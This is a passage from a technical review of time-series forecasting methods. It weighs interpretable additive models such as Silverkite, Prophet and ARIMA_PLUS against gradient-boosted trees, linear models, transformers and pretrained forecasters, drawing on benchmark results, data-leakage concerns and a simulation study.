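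The most serious gap is the choice of comparison models. Testing whether readability reduces accuracy requires at least one model that gives up readability to gain accuracy. Prophet is as readable as Silverkite, and ARIMA, though harder to read, is an older linear method. The team tested no boosted trees, neural network or pretrained model, so the results leave open whether Silverkite sacrifices accuracy for readability. They support the narrower claim that Silverkite's defaults beat those of two older tools on most of these series.

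### What autoregression contributes

Silverkite differs from Prophet in having lags, interactions, seasonal changepoints and a different search for trend changepoints. Hosseini and colleagues did not report the benchmark with the lags removed, but comparing horizons gives some evidence of how much the lags matter. Recent values help most at short range, so any advantage from autoregression should shrink as the horizon grows. The table shows how much lower Silverkite's error was than Prophet's on the daily series.

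| Daily series | 1 day | 7 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views, bike rentals and traffic (averaged) | 18% | 4% | 5% |
| Bitcoin transactions | 55% | 48% | 33% |

On the three series shaped by human routines, three-quarters of the advantage over Prophet disappears within a week. The other features together improve on Prophet by only 4% or 5%, and some of that may come from lags of a week or more. A business that plans a month ahead from a series like these would gain little accuracy by switching.

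Bitcoin transactions differ from the other series because their level wanders and the calendar explains little of that movement. Even a month-old value therefore predicts them better than Prophet's trend, which by default cannot change slope during the last fifth of the history, about two years for this series. Silverkite's later changepoints may also have helped. This series accounts for 90% of Silverkite's average lead over Prophet 30 days ahead.

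On hourly data, Silverkite's error is 64% lower than Prophet's one hour ahead and still 54% lower a day ahead. In the LinkedIn team's bike-rental test, lags cut the error of 24-hour forecasts by about 17%. If they helped by a similar amount here, most of the lead comes from something else. The most likely source is the interaction that gives weekends their own daily pattern, since Prophet's defaults fit a single daily pattern for the whole week. But Silverkite's lags also include the same hour in previous weeks, which carries some of the weekend pattern, so separating the two effects would require a rerun without lags.

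### Prophet against simple statistical methods

Prophet has had many more independent tests than Silverkite. The largest source is the *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021), a public collection of datasets with error tables for standard methods. *ARIMA_PLUS* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares the published scores for the archive's datasets with those of Google's additive forecaster. Prophet had a lower MASE than exponential smoothing on only about a third of the datasets. Several rows below come from M4, a 2018 forecasting competition with 100,000 series.

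| Dataset | Number of series | Exponential smoothing | Prophet | ARIMA_PLUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 monthly | 48,000 | 0.948 | 1.367 | 0.939 |
| M4 daily | 4,227 | 1.239 | 3.698 | 1.515 |
| Daily cash withdrawals (NN5) | 111 | 0.865 | 0.883 | 0.943 |
| Hourly road traffic | 862 | 2.294 | 1.316 | 0.964 |
| M4 hourly | 414 | 26.690 | 1.776 | 1.074 |

Prophet's clearest advantages over exponential smoothing are mostly on hourly or half-hourly data, which have both daily and weekly patterns. Standard exponential smoothing can model only one of them. Prophet compares worst on series whose level drifts, such as the M4 daily series. Forecasts for these cover only the next 14 days, so a smooth curve that misses the latest level is wrong from the start. On the cash withdrawals, which have a strong weekly pattern, the two methods are nearly equally accurate.

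Later papers also reuse the archive's scores. Abdikhadir's 2025 figures for Prophet and exponential smoothing on the 2016 competition appear in Cheng and colleagues' table, so the two papers probably report the same measurement.

Retail tests gave similar results. In *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts*, Feddersen and Cleophas (2024) forecast daily sales up to two weeks ahead for 701 strong-selling product lines at three retailers. Prophet and a seasonal ARIMA were less accurate than exponential smoothing at all three retailers, even though they used outside variables and exponential smoothing used only past sales.

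Hasan, Kabir and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Study on Forecasting of Retail Sales*, found a far larger gap when forecasting 28 days of sales for 300 Walmart products. The RMSE was 1.10 units for ARIMA and 6.97 for Prophet. For household goods alone, it was 0.84 for ARIMA and 11.29 for Prophet. Much of the gap probably comes from how they set up Prophet, with daily, weekly, monthly, quarterly and yearly patterns. For one hobby product that sells a few units a day, the component plots show yearly effects between −200% and 200% and a jump of 600% on one holiday. Prophet's default penalty barely shrinks seasonal and holiday effects, so the model could easily fit noise.

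The most recent test is less one-sided. *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* compares Prophet with several ARIMA versions, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and other methods on one financial and one retail series. Prophet was significantly worse than ARIMA and the random forest on the financial series and significantly better than every rival on the retail one, with both p-values below 0.01. The retail series has several seasonal patterns, and Prophet also does well on such series in the archive. The differences on these two series are unlikely to be due to chance, but one retail series is not enough to establish that others would behave the same way.

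None of these comparisons includes Silverkite, so its 2022 scores still lack an outside check of this size.

### NeuralProphet

Three newer designs still sum components but replace some of them. Triebe and colleagues tested NeuralProphet, which adds autoregression to Prophet's components, on 16 series ranging from monthly air-passenger numbers to wind power recorded every minute. Their MASE divides the forecast error by the average absolute change from one step to the next, so a score of 1 matches a forecast that repeats the latest value.

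| Model | 1 step | 3 steps | 15 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralProphet, 30 lags | 0.62 | 0.99 | 2.07 | – |
| NeuralProphet, 120 lags | 0.62 | 0.94 | 1.97 | 3.77 |
| NeuralProphet, 120 lags and a hidden layer of 32 units | 0.63 | 0.92 | 1.81 | 3.06 |

Without lags, NeuralProphet scored 8.49 and Prophet 8.54, so the change of software and fitting method made almost no difference on average. Triebe and colleagues conclude that NeuralProphet cuts the error by 55% to 92%, which is the gap between 8.54 and the scores of the lagged versions. But the models did different tasks. Prophet forecast the last tenth of each series in one go, while the lagged models received each new observation as the test moved forward. For the hourly electricity load of the Texas grid, Prophet had to forecast up to about 21 months ahead, and the lagged models one hour. *A flexible forecasting model for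 production systems* avoids this by giving every method the same horizon. So does *Comparing Prophet and Deep Learning to ARIMA in Forecasting Wholesale Food Prices* (2021), which refits Prophet on all earlier weeks before each one-week forecast.

The breakdown by subject is more useful to a business. On energy series, Prophet scored 11.13 and the 120-lag model scored 0.46 one step ahead. On series of human activity (air passengers, births and the Manning page views), Prophet scored 1.11 over the whole test block. The 120-lag model scored 0.67 one step ahead but 1.38 at 60 steps, worse than Prophet even though Prophet was forecasting much further ahead. The 120-lag model's average excludes the short air-passenger series, so the two averages cover slightly different data. Adding hidden layers lowered its 60-step score to 1.05 but raised its one-step score to 0.75. Triebe and colleagues explain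 that recent values lose their influence quickly in human activity, and that regular patterns dominate at long range.

They also checked whether the components are correct, using artificial series built from known parts. Prophet and NeuralProphet both recovered monthly seasonality and events almost perfectly but had trouble with the yearly pattern. NeuralProphet's trend had a fraction of Prophet's error. Its autoregression component, however, was hardly closer to the true one than a line of zeros, because the module takes in the whole series, including trend and seasonality. NeuralProphet took 20.5 seconds on average to train, compared with 5.1 for Prophet, but only 0.16 seconds to forecast, compared with 2.16.

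### Hierarchical neural additive models

Feddersen and Cleophas keep the sum and let a neural network choose the coefficients afresh for every date. Their forecast is

$$\hat y(t) = \ell(t) + \sum_i c_i(t)\,x_i(t)$$

where $\ell(t)$ is a level projected from past sales, $x_i(t)$ is an outside variable such as a promotion, and $c_i(t)$ is its coefficient on that date. The analyst ranks the variables, for example weekday, price, promotion and holiday. The network may use only the variable itself, those ranked below it and background information such as past sales when it sets a coefficient. The weekday effect therefore ignores promotions, while the promotion effect can depend on the weekday.

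Suppose the network outputs a level of 1,950 orders for the shop, a Saturday effect of −150, and a promotion effect of 300 on weekdays but 200 on Saturdays. The forecast for a Saturday promotion is 1,950 − 150 + 200 = 2,000. The analyst can see how the three numbers add up, but not why the network produced a Saturday promotion effect of 200.

A single network learns from all of a retailer's products, whereas Prophet, ARIMA and exponential smoothing are fitted to each product separately. The table gives the average absolute error after dividing each product's errors by that product's standard deviation.

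| Model | Walmart | Favorita (Ecuador) | Medium-sized retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical neural additive model | 0.571 | 0.430 | 0.428 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.748 | 0.591 | 0.647 |
| Seasonal ARIMA with outside variables | 0.796 | 0.637 | 0.715 |
| Prophet | 0.838 | 0.643 | 0.674 |

The new model's error was 24% to 34% lower than that of exponential smoothing and within about 5% of that of a much more flexible transformer network. The test doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the changing coefficients and how much from pooling data across products. Pooling alone can reduce error a great deal. On hourly electricity use by 321 customers, the Monash archive reports a mean absolute error of 537 for one linear regression on past values fitted to all customers together. The error was 846 for simple exponential smoothing and 868 for an ARIMA model with Fourier terms, fitted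 to each customer separately.

Feddersen and Cleophas kept only products with high and steady sales, so the results may not apply to slow sellers. Training took 5.4 to 8.4 hours on a graphics processor. On a laptop, exponential smoothing produced all its forecasts in at most ten minutes, and Prophet in at most two hours.

The additive form also limits what the model can learn. If the promotion column is 0 on a date, the promotion effect is 0 whatever coefficient the network assigns. In one Favorita example, sales stayed high on a day without a promotion between promotion days. The transformer forecast this correctly, but the additive model could not. The additive model also tended to forecast poorly after sudden changes in level.

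### ARIMA_PLUS

Google's forecaster, which runs inside its BigQuery data warehouse, drops the single regression. It estimates the components one after another:

1. Fill gaps in the series.
2. Estimate the holiday effects and remove them.
3. Remove isolated spikes and dips.
4. Extract the seasonal patterns.
5. Remove sudden jumps in level.
6. Fit an ARIMA model to what is left and extend it.
7. Add the seasonal and holiday effects back.

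The forecast is still a sum that an analyst can plot, but ARIMA supplies the trend, so it starts from recent values instead of continuing a fitted line. The fifth step handles the overnight jumps that a hinge trend has to spread over weeks. A second version of the model adds a ridge regression for outside variables. On one daily air pollution series, adding wind speed and temperature lowered the model's mean absolute error over 30 days from 2.52 to 2.33.

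Cheng and colleagues tested ARIMA_PLUS on 42 datasets from the Monash archive, which left them little room to pick favourable series, and they published the code. In a comparison of about two dozen methods, including neural networks, they report a geometric mean MASE 17% better than that of the next-best method. A geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes a root, so a given percentage change in MASE counts equally on every dataset. ARIMA_PLUS ranked first on 11 of the 41 datasets with enough scores to compare and in the top five on 19. On the other 22, at least five methods beat it, and those methods varied by dataset. Its average rank was 8.5, against 9.6 for the runner-up.

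A surprising amount of the 17% comes from one dataset, daily sunspots, where ARIMA_PLUS has a MASE of 0.00173 and exponential smoothing has 0.128. ARIMA_PLUS's MAPE of exactly 100% and symmetric MAPE of exactly 200% are the scores of a forecast of zero, and all but one of the 30 test days were zero; the other had a value of 2. This lucky month alone lowers ARIMA_PLUS's geometric mean by 10% relative to exponential smoothing. Tests from several origins would have included months with more sunspots. Counting wins is a steadier measure, and ARIMA_PLUS beat Prophet on more than three-quarters of the datasets and exponential smoothing on about three in five. Cheng and colleagues took the rivals' scores from the archive's website and did not rerun the models, so any difference in set-up would also affect the comparison.

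The ARIMA part needs little tuning. Letting the software search more complex ARIMA models made the forecasts slightly worse, and extending the history it uses from 128 to 2,048 points improved MASE by only 1.86% while adding 58% to the training time. With a history of 32 points for the trend, Google's servers took an hour and a half to forecast 100 million series.

The analyst's knowledge of the business can matter more than any of these settings. Cheng and colleagues forecast a year of daily views of the Wikipedia page for Google I/O, Google's annual developer conference. With only public holidays in the model, the forecast largely missed the spike in May 2022. Adding the conference dates cut the mean absolute error over three days around the event from 1,303 views to 548. In the decomposition of the past, the holiday component's share of the total squared size of all the components rose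 from 2.3% to 50.9%, and the share of unexplained spikes fell from 51.4% to 10.1%.

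## Accuracy against black-box forecasters

LinkedIn's benchmark left out models that give up interpretability for accuracy. The main kinds used in practice are large ensembles of decision trees, neural networks trained on the data at hand, and neural networks pretrained on many other series.

### Gradient-boosted trees

A decision tree sorts the rows of a feature table with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the day is a Saturday or whether last week's orders exceeded 1,900, and forecasts one number for each resulting group. Gradient boosting builds hundreds of small trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The forecast is also a sum, in this case of the trees' outputs, but each tree mixes several features, so no single term gives the effect of Saturday. Trees find interactions by themselves, though, so the shop would not need a Saturday-times-holiday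 column.

The feature table for XGBoost, a popular boosting program, can look much like Silverkite's. For daily data with a weekly cycle, *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) uses the last 14 values, the mean and standard deviation of the last 3, 7 and 14 days, and the position in the week. XGBoost then forecasts one day at a time, using its earlier forecasts as inputs.

Trees cannot extend a trend. Every date after the last split on the day number falls into the same group, so the forecast trend is flat from there on. If the shop's last group covers days 670 to 699 and the table has only calendar columns, the forecast for an ordinary day a year ahead is that group's average, about 1,942 orders, while the true trend is 2,132. An advantage of flat forecasts is that the unrecorded promotion, which added about 750 orders to the hinge trend's year-ahead forecast, would add only about 23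 here. Forecasters who use trees on growing series usually remove the trend first, or forecast changes instead of levels.

The best-known evidence for trees is the M5 competition of 2020, in which entrants forecast 28 days of sales for about 3,000 products in ten Walmart stores. According to *t0* (2026), the technical report on a pretrained forecaster, gradient-boosted trees were prominent among the top entries and were the usual choice until recently. The result does not show how much of the advantage comes from the trees themselves. Entrants could also pool all products in one model, which Prophet and Silverkite cannot do, and many of the series consist mostly of zeros and small whole numbers, which a smooth trend describes badly.

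Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *When, Not How Much*, compared a linear model with trees at ranking the next 64 periods by the chance of any activity. They used five collections of sparse series, including M5 and the Ecuadorian retailer Favorita. For daily series, logistic regression (a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes) and LightGBM (another boosting program) both received the past 364 values. As a yardstick, they also trained linear models on the internal features of six pretrained networks. These beat logistic regression in 22 of 30 comparisons, but even the best of them beat LightGBM on only three of the five datasets. The two counts are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that LightGBM predicted better than logistic regression from the same history. A linear model with weekday and holiday columns might have come closer, since logistic regression had to infer the calendar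 from raw past values.

### Linear models against transformers

A neural network passes its inputs through a series of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the forecast error. A transformer adds attention, which computes, for each input, how much weight to give every other stretch of the history. Such networks can represent interactions that nobody specified in advance, but an individual weight usually has no meaning that an analyst could check.

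In 2022 Zeng and colleagues tested several transformers for long-range forecasting against plain linear models, and the linear models won. Their best-known model, DLinear, splits the last $L$ values of a series into a moving average and a remainder, multiplies each part by its own table of weights, and adds the results. If $x$ is the list of past values and $M$ the table that computes the moving average, the forecast is

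$$\hat y = W_1Mx + W_2(I-M)x = \big(W_1M+W_2(I-M)\big)x$$

The right-hand side shows that one table of weights could do the same job. DLinear is therefore a linear autoregression with one row of weights per forecast step, like the default module in NeuralProphet. *CATS-Linear* (Jibao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists many later linear variants and cites a proof that several of them are mathematically equivalent and close to ordinary linear regression.

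Newer transformers have since caught up in some tests but not in others. The table compares DLinear with three transformers on hourly data, using mean squared error after rescaling each series. The columns with 96 hours of history come from Chen and colleagues, who forecast 96 hours ahead. Those with 512 hours come from *PatchDecomp* (Tomioka and Yoshimura, 2026), which forecasts 192 hours ahead.

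| Model | Electricity, 96 hours | Electricity, 512 hours | Traffic, 96 hours | Traffic, 512 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.210 | 0.149 | 0.696 | 0.433 |
| PatchTST | 0.180 | 0.159 | – | 0.426 |
| iTransformer | 0.163 | 0.259 | 0.442 | 0.457 |
| Autoformer | 0.202 | 0.310 | 0.654 | 0.631 |

With 96 hours of history, DLinear came last on both datasets. Four days of history do not include the same hour a week earlier, and DLinear has no calendar columns, so it could not use the weekly pattern. With three weeks of history, it had the lowest error on electricity and came within 2% of the best transformer on traffic, even though it had to forecast twice as far ahead. The two tests also differ in that Tomioka and Yoshimura gave each model one series at a time, while iTransformer gains from reading many related series together. Still, the comparison supports Silverkite's use of both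 calendar columns and lags, because a linear model can do well only when its columns contain the pattern.

DLinear needs far more data than one shop has. With 512 past values and 192 forecast steps, a single weight table holds about 98,000 numbers. Jibao and colleagues use a standard result for least squares to show the cost. Fitting $L$ weights to $N$ rows raises the expected squared error above the noise variance $\sigma^2$ by

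$$\frac{L}{N}\,\sigma^2$$

If the shop used 56 lags, it would have 644 complete rows, and estimating the weights would add error equal to 8.7% of the noise variance at each forecast step. Fitting one model to 100 similar products would reduce this estimation error to about 0.09%. But if the products need different weights, the shared model is biased, and more data does not remove the bias. As a compromise, CATS-Linear sorts series into groups and fits one linear model per group. Its mean squared error was 8% lower than that of rivals with fixed settings. Silverkite reduces estimation error within a single series by replacing many lags with a few averages.

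### Electricity prices

Day-ahead electricity prices are a useful test because forecasters in this field take linear models seriously. A standard alternative to deep networks is a separate lasso regression for each hour of the day. The inputs are the hourly prices of recent days and of the same day a week earlier, forecasts of demand and wind power, and indicators for the day of the week. There can be a few hundred inputs, and the lasso drops most of them. The model lacks Prophet's trend and Fourier terms, but it is still a penalised additive model, and an analyst can inspect every remaining coefficient.

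Many comparisons between neural networks leave out regularised linear models such as the lasso. Tomioka and Yoshimura tested six networks on five markets, including Nord Pool, Germany and the PJM grid in the eastern United States. PatchDecomp had the lowest mean absolute error in two markets, and the temporal fusion transformer, which combines attention with a recurrent network, had the lowest in the other three. In Germany, the errors ranged from 4.58 for the best network to 9.15 for the worst. Including a lasso would have shown which networks were accurate enough to justify their complexity.

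The same study offers indirect evidence that a linear model would have most of the useful information. PatchDecomp relied most on the prices of the last 24 hours and on the next day's forecast demand and generation, which are all columns in a lasso price model. But a linear model with a single coefficient for demand would miss curvature, because prices often rise slowly with demand when there is spare capacity and steeply when there is little.

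### Pretrained models and the public benchmarks

A pretrained forecasting model learns from a large collection of real and artificial series before it is given the series of interest. The forecaster then feeds in that series' history, and the network outputs a forecast without changing its weights (zero-shot forecasting). Amazon's Chronos-2 (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) has 120 million weights. It cuts each series into short patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. Its layers alternate between attention across time, which relates patches of the same series, and attention across a group, which relates the series to outside variables such as planned promotions. The model outputs a set of quantiles for up to 1,024 future steps in one pass.

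The comparisons mostly use two public benchmarks. GIFT-Eval has 97 tasks, most of which supply only past values. fev-bench has 100 tasks, 68 of which involve several related series or outside variables. The table shows selected scores, as of 15 October 2026, from *Timestral* (2026), the report on a family of models from the French company Mistral. The GIFT-Eval score is the geometric mean, over tasks, of the model's MASE divided by that of a seasonal naive forecast, so lower is better. The fev-bench score is the average improvement in MASE over the seasonal naive forecast, so higher is better.

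| Model | Developer | GIFT-Eval relative MASE | fev-bench improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral-209M | Mistral | 0.658 | 39.5% |
| t0-gamma | The Forecasting Company | 0.661 | 38.0% |
| TimesFM-3 | Google | 0.667 | 37.8% |
| Chronos-2 | Amazon | 0.698 | 35.5% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Google | 0.705 | 30.2% |

Timestral-209M led on every reported metric, but the top three models were less than two percentage points apart on fev-bench. Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026, so the ranking is changing within weeks.

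These models also beat forecasters fitted to each task. On fev-bench, Ansari and colleagues report that Chronos-2's improvement was 11.8 percentage points larger than that of CatBoost, a boosting program and the best task-specific method for point forecasts. CatBoost's improvement was therefore about 24%, and Chronos-2's error was about 15% lower. The leading statistical method, a combination of exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta, won fewer of its pairwise comparisons than CatBoost did. The review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that three pretrained models each had a lower error than every statistical or neural baseline in its table, which uses a snapshot of GIFT-Eval.

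Average scores over a hundred tasks can hide failures on simple series. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests pretrained models on series generated from 28 simple processes, such as straight lines, sine waves and exponential growth. Forecasts from Chronos-2 and two other pretrained models leaned towards the historical average and underestimated exponential growth, which a linear model on the log scale can follow.

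Pretrained models were also weak at using leading indicators, outside variables that move before the series does. Ghoroghchian and colleagues compared Chronos-2 with an 840-weight DLinear at forecasting the flow of the Delaware River at one gauge, with and without data from a second gauge 100 miles away. The levels at the two gauges move about 14 hours apart. Adding the second gauge reduced DLinear's MASE from 8.82 to 6.69, but Chronos-2's only from 7.16 to 6.74. In an artificial test that supplied future Nvidia share prices as the indicator, DLinear's error fell by 62% and Chronos-2's by 6%. The river result is less one-sided than DLinear's larger improvement suggests, because Chronos-2 was already much better without the second gauge. But if a business knows that website visits lead its orders by a week, one lagged column in a linear model may capture more of the relationship than a pretrained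 network does.

### Test data seen in pretraining

A pretrained model may have seen the test series, or close copies of them, during training. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites an audit by Meyer and colleagues of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models. Only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in the training data of any model. An overlap of 0.1% can shift the MAPE by 8 to 29 percentage points.

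Developers try to keep test data out of pretraining. GIFT-Eval supplies a separate pretraining collection that excludes its test datasets, and TimesFM-3 uses it. But TimesFM-3 also trains on Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, which may well include the Peyton Manning series, so comparing it with Prophet and Silverkite on that series would prove little. The original Chronos models were trained on the monthly series of the M4 competition, except for the last 18 months of each, so testing them on those months does not measure their accuracy on unfamiliar series.

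Prophet and Silverkite are fitted from scratch to each series, so they cannot gain from such leaks. A test without leaks needs either data from after the training period or series that did not exist before the experiment.

### A simulation with nine known processes

Ebrahim and colleagues chose the second option. They generated 7,200 series from nine processes at four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), with 200 series in each of the 36 scenarios. They wrote down the processes, methods and tests on 8 September 2026, before they produced any forecasts.

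Four processes follow ARIMA models, one of them seasonal, and a fifth follows exponential smoothing with trend and seasonality. A sixth has an ARIMA-type mean, but its noise alternates between calm and volatile periods. The remaining three fit neither family. One has a level that jumps suddenly, one has growth that levels off at a ceiling, and one represents a product that sells in only 30% of periods.

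The table compares TimesFM-3 with a seasonal naive forecast, Theta, automatic exponential smoothing, automatic ARIMA and a combination of the last three, all forecasting 12 steps ahead. The classical methods received the true length of the season, 12 steps, while TimesFM-3 received only the history. The table divides each method's MASE by the lowest MASE in the same scenario, so the best method scores 1.

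| Method | Median | Worst | Worst without the two shortest seasonal scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Combination | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |

TimesFM-3 was never more than 1.31 times as bad as the best method, while every classical method was at least 2.2 times as bad in at least one scenario. Automatic ARIMA was nearly as good as TimesFM-3 in a typical scenario. The other four pretrained models had worst ratios ranging from 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5 to 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt, with Chronos-2 at 2.75. Ebrahim and colleagues defined the worst-case summary after fixing the protocol, so it describes the results and does not test a prior prediction.

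#### Seasonal series

The classical methods failed worst with 24 observations, which cover only two seasonal cycles. Ebrahim and colleagues had expected these methods to have their largest advantage there, on data generated by the methods' own model families. Instead, the automatic procedures almost always chose models with no seasonal component. On the seasonal ARIMA process, automatic ARIMA had a MASE of 2.28, against 1.32 for TimesFM-3. The seasonal naive forecast, which estimates no parameters, scored about 1.05 or better.

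Some of the gap therefore reflects how the software selects models. In a further version of the experiment, parameters varied from series to series, and the classical methods tested for a season instead of being given its length. Automatic ARIMA's worst ratio was then 1.58 and TimesFM-3's was 1.55. The best score in the shortest scenarios got worse because the seasonal naive forecast was no longer given the true season length, while ARIMA itself did not improve.

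With at least four cycles, automatic ARIMA's error on the seasonal ARIMA process was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's. Even the seasonal naive forecast beat TimesFM-3 on this process at every length. On the exponential smoothing process, ARIMA's error was 4% to 12% lower than TimesFM-3's. Knowing the structure helped further. An ARIMA model that was given the correct form and only had to estimate its coefficients beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 scenarios on ARIMA data.

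When Ebrahim and colleagues also gave TimesFM-3 sine and cosine columns for the month, the simplest Fourier terms, its error rose in seven of the eight seasonal scenarios. It is an open question how best to encode the calendar for pretrained models, and *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compares seven ways. In a regression, the same columns either help describe a seasonal pattern or, if there is none, receive small coefficients.

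#### Breaks and saturating growth

In the break scenarios, the level jumped by ten times the standard deviation of the noise after 70% of the history. TimesFM-3 was slightly more accurate than the classical methods, and when the size of the jump was varied, its advantage grew with the jump. The methods differed more in their prediction intervals. The classical methods treated the jump as ordinary noise, which widened their 80% intervals so much that they contained 97% to 100% of outcomes. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and contained 83% to 89%. In an additive model, a step column would also keep such a jump out of the noise estimate.

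On growth towards a ceiling, the ranking at 12 steps depended on the length of the history. Automatic ARIMA had its worst ratio outside the two shortest seasonal scenarios, 1.62, on this process. In the version with varying parameters, TimesFM-3 also had its worst ratio on this process, and that ratio rose to between 1.49 and 1.56.

A more serious failure appeared when Ebrahim and colleagues regenerated the series to forecast 48 steps ahead. In the longest saturating series, growth had stopped near 200 before the forecast began and the true values stayed there, but all three pretrained models in this test forecast a decline. By the last step, the average forecast had fallen to 128 for TimesFM-3, 146 for Chronos-2 and 98 for TimesFM-2.5. TimesFM-3's MASE was 8.37, against 2.51 for automatic ARIMA and 1.11 for repeating the last value. The cause is unknown. In an additive model, an analyst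 who saw the trend component fall from 200 to 128 could replace it with a flat one, but TimesFM-3 has no trend setting to change.

On the other processes, automatic ARIMA had the smaller worst case from steps 25 to 48 (1.41 against 1.80), although TimesFM-3 was slightly closer to the best method in the median scenario. Classical methods are not always more accurate at long horizons. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports a symmetric percentage error of 28% for Chronos-2 and more than 65% for ARIMA at 1,800 steps on EdgeTraffic, one of its datasets.

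#### Products that sell rarely

On the process with sales in 30% of periods, TimesFM-3's MASE was 22% to 27% lower than that of the best general-purpose classical method, but a forecast of zero for every period had an even lower MASE. The median minimises absolute error, and it is zero when most periods have no sales, so MASE favours a forecast that would leave a shop with no stock. When Ebrahim and colleagues used the mean of TimesFM-3's quantiles as the forecast instead, it performed about as well as the average of past sales.

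Schoess and von Wangenheim found a related weakness on real data. They compared the point forecasts of 12 pretrained models with simple references, such as a seasonal profile of how often a sale occurred at each position in the cycle. On a scale where 0 is a random ranking of days and 1 is a perfect one, the best pretrained model beat the reference by at most 0.031 on any dataset. On M5, the median score of the pretrained models was slightly below the reference. A forecast of median sales is zero whether the chance of a sale is 1% or 49%, so it cannot rank such days. A seasonal profile can rank them, and a planner can read it directly.

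#### Real series

Ebrahim and colleagues checked the results on 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition. When each method saw only the last 24 months, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 1.046, against 1.175 for automatic ARIMA and 1.096 for the classical combination. With the full history, a median of 281 months, TimesFM-3 and the combination tied at 0.929, and ARIMA scored 0.939. Four of the original 2018 entries still ranked ahead of every pretrained model on the competition's overall score.

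M4 may have leaked into some models' training data, so they added 101 American economic series and forecast January 2025 to June 2026, a period after the documented end of TimesFM-3's training data. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average MASE at 0.540, followed by the combination at 0.556 and TimesFM-3 at 0.607, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average error because it extended a recent movement too far, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates. A hinge trend does much the same after a late changepoint.

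### What the evidence allows for Silverkite

None of these comparisons includes Silverkite, and the simulation has no regression on calendar columns. The closest direct test is *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (2026), which forecasts electricity use in one university building. Its models include ridge regression, XGBoost, Prophet, a recurrent neural network and TimesFM 2.5. Ridge and XGBoost receive the same 30 columns, and the software refits ridge at each forecast date. Results from one building do not establish how such models rank on business series in general, and Prophet is at a disadvantage because it receives only past consumption, the calendar and holidays.

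The study also includes two hybrids of ridge and TimesFM. In one, ridge corrects TimesFM's errors. In the other, ridge makes the first forecast and TimesFM forecasts the residuals. The second is attractive for a business that wants explanations, because the ridge forecast still splits into components and the black-box model adds one further part, whose size the analyst can plot.

The scores cannot be combined into a single ranking that includes Silverkite. Silverkite beat ARIMA in LinkedIn's benchmark, but that ARIMA probably ran without a seasonal component, so the result cannot be compared with the pretrained models' results against seasonal ARIMA. The M5 and fev-bench results for trees are more informative, since trees can use the same lags, calendar columns and outside variables as Silverkite. If a penalised regression did as well as CatBoost across fev-bench, Timestral-209M's error would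 still be about 21% lower. For the shop, that would reduce an average miss of 30 orders to about 24. This is a rough guess, because a regression extends trends that trees cannot and misses interactions that trees find.

The average also combines situations that favour different models. A pretrained model has the clearest advantage when a series is short, when thousands of series need forecasts, or when nobody has time to examine each one. An additive model has its best chance on a long series with a stable season and events that the analyst can date. Automatic ARIMA's advantage after four cycles gives this some support, as does Google's conference example, in which one set of dates more than halved the error around the event. But Chronos-2 and its successors also accept planned events as inputs, so interpretable models are no longer the only ones that can use this knowledge. The evidence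 does not show that additive regression generally matches current black-box forecasters, though it may match or beat them on individual business series.

### Neural forecasters that output contributions

Some neural networks produce forecasts as sums of contributions. FreqLens, the model that Chen and colleagues proposed, learns 32 wave periods from the data and selects eight of them. A separate small network turns each selected wave into a contribution. The final forecast combines their sum with the output of an ordinary network that reads the whole input:

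$$\hat y = \alpha\,\hat y_{\text{waves}} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat y_{\text{rest}}$$

Only the first part of the forecast, weighted by $\alpha$, has an explanation. The model learned an average $\alpha$ of 0.59 on road traffic and 0.65 on weather, so more than a third of the weight fell on the unexplained part. On traffic, the model's mean squared error was lower than the best transformer's (0.268 against 0.442), but its mean absolute error was higher (0.362 against 0.302). On electricity consumption, its mean squared error was nearly five times the best transformer's.

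The learned periods also need careful interpretation. On traffic, all five training runs learned waves of about 24.6 and 11.8 hours, close to the daily and half-daily cycles. A 24.6-hour wave drifts 2.4 hours from the clock in four days, whereas a Fourier column stays aligned because the analyst sets its period to exactly 24 hours. On weather, Chen and colleagues report that every run discovered a weekly cycle of 160 hours from inputs that cover only 16 hours. But the model caps periods at ten times the input length, which is exactly 160 hours, so the runs probably hit that limit instead of finding a weekly cycle.

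A further test raises doubts about the contributions. Chen and colleagues removed the most important waves and measured how much the forecast changed. Removing eight should delete the whole explained part, yet on the weather data the rescaled forecast changed by only about 0.000003. Either the test is faulty or the waves contribute almost nothing. The proof that the contributions add up does not settle which, because tiny contributions can also add up exactly.

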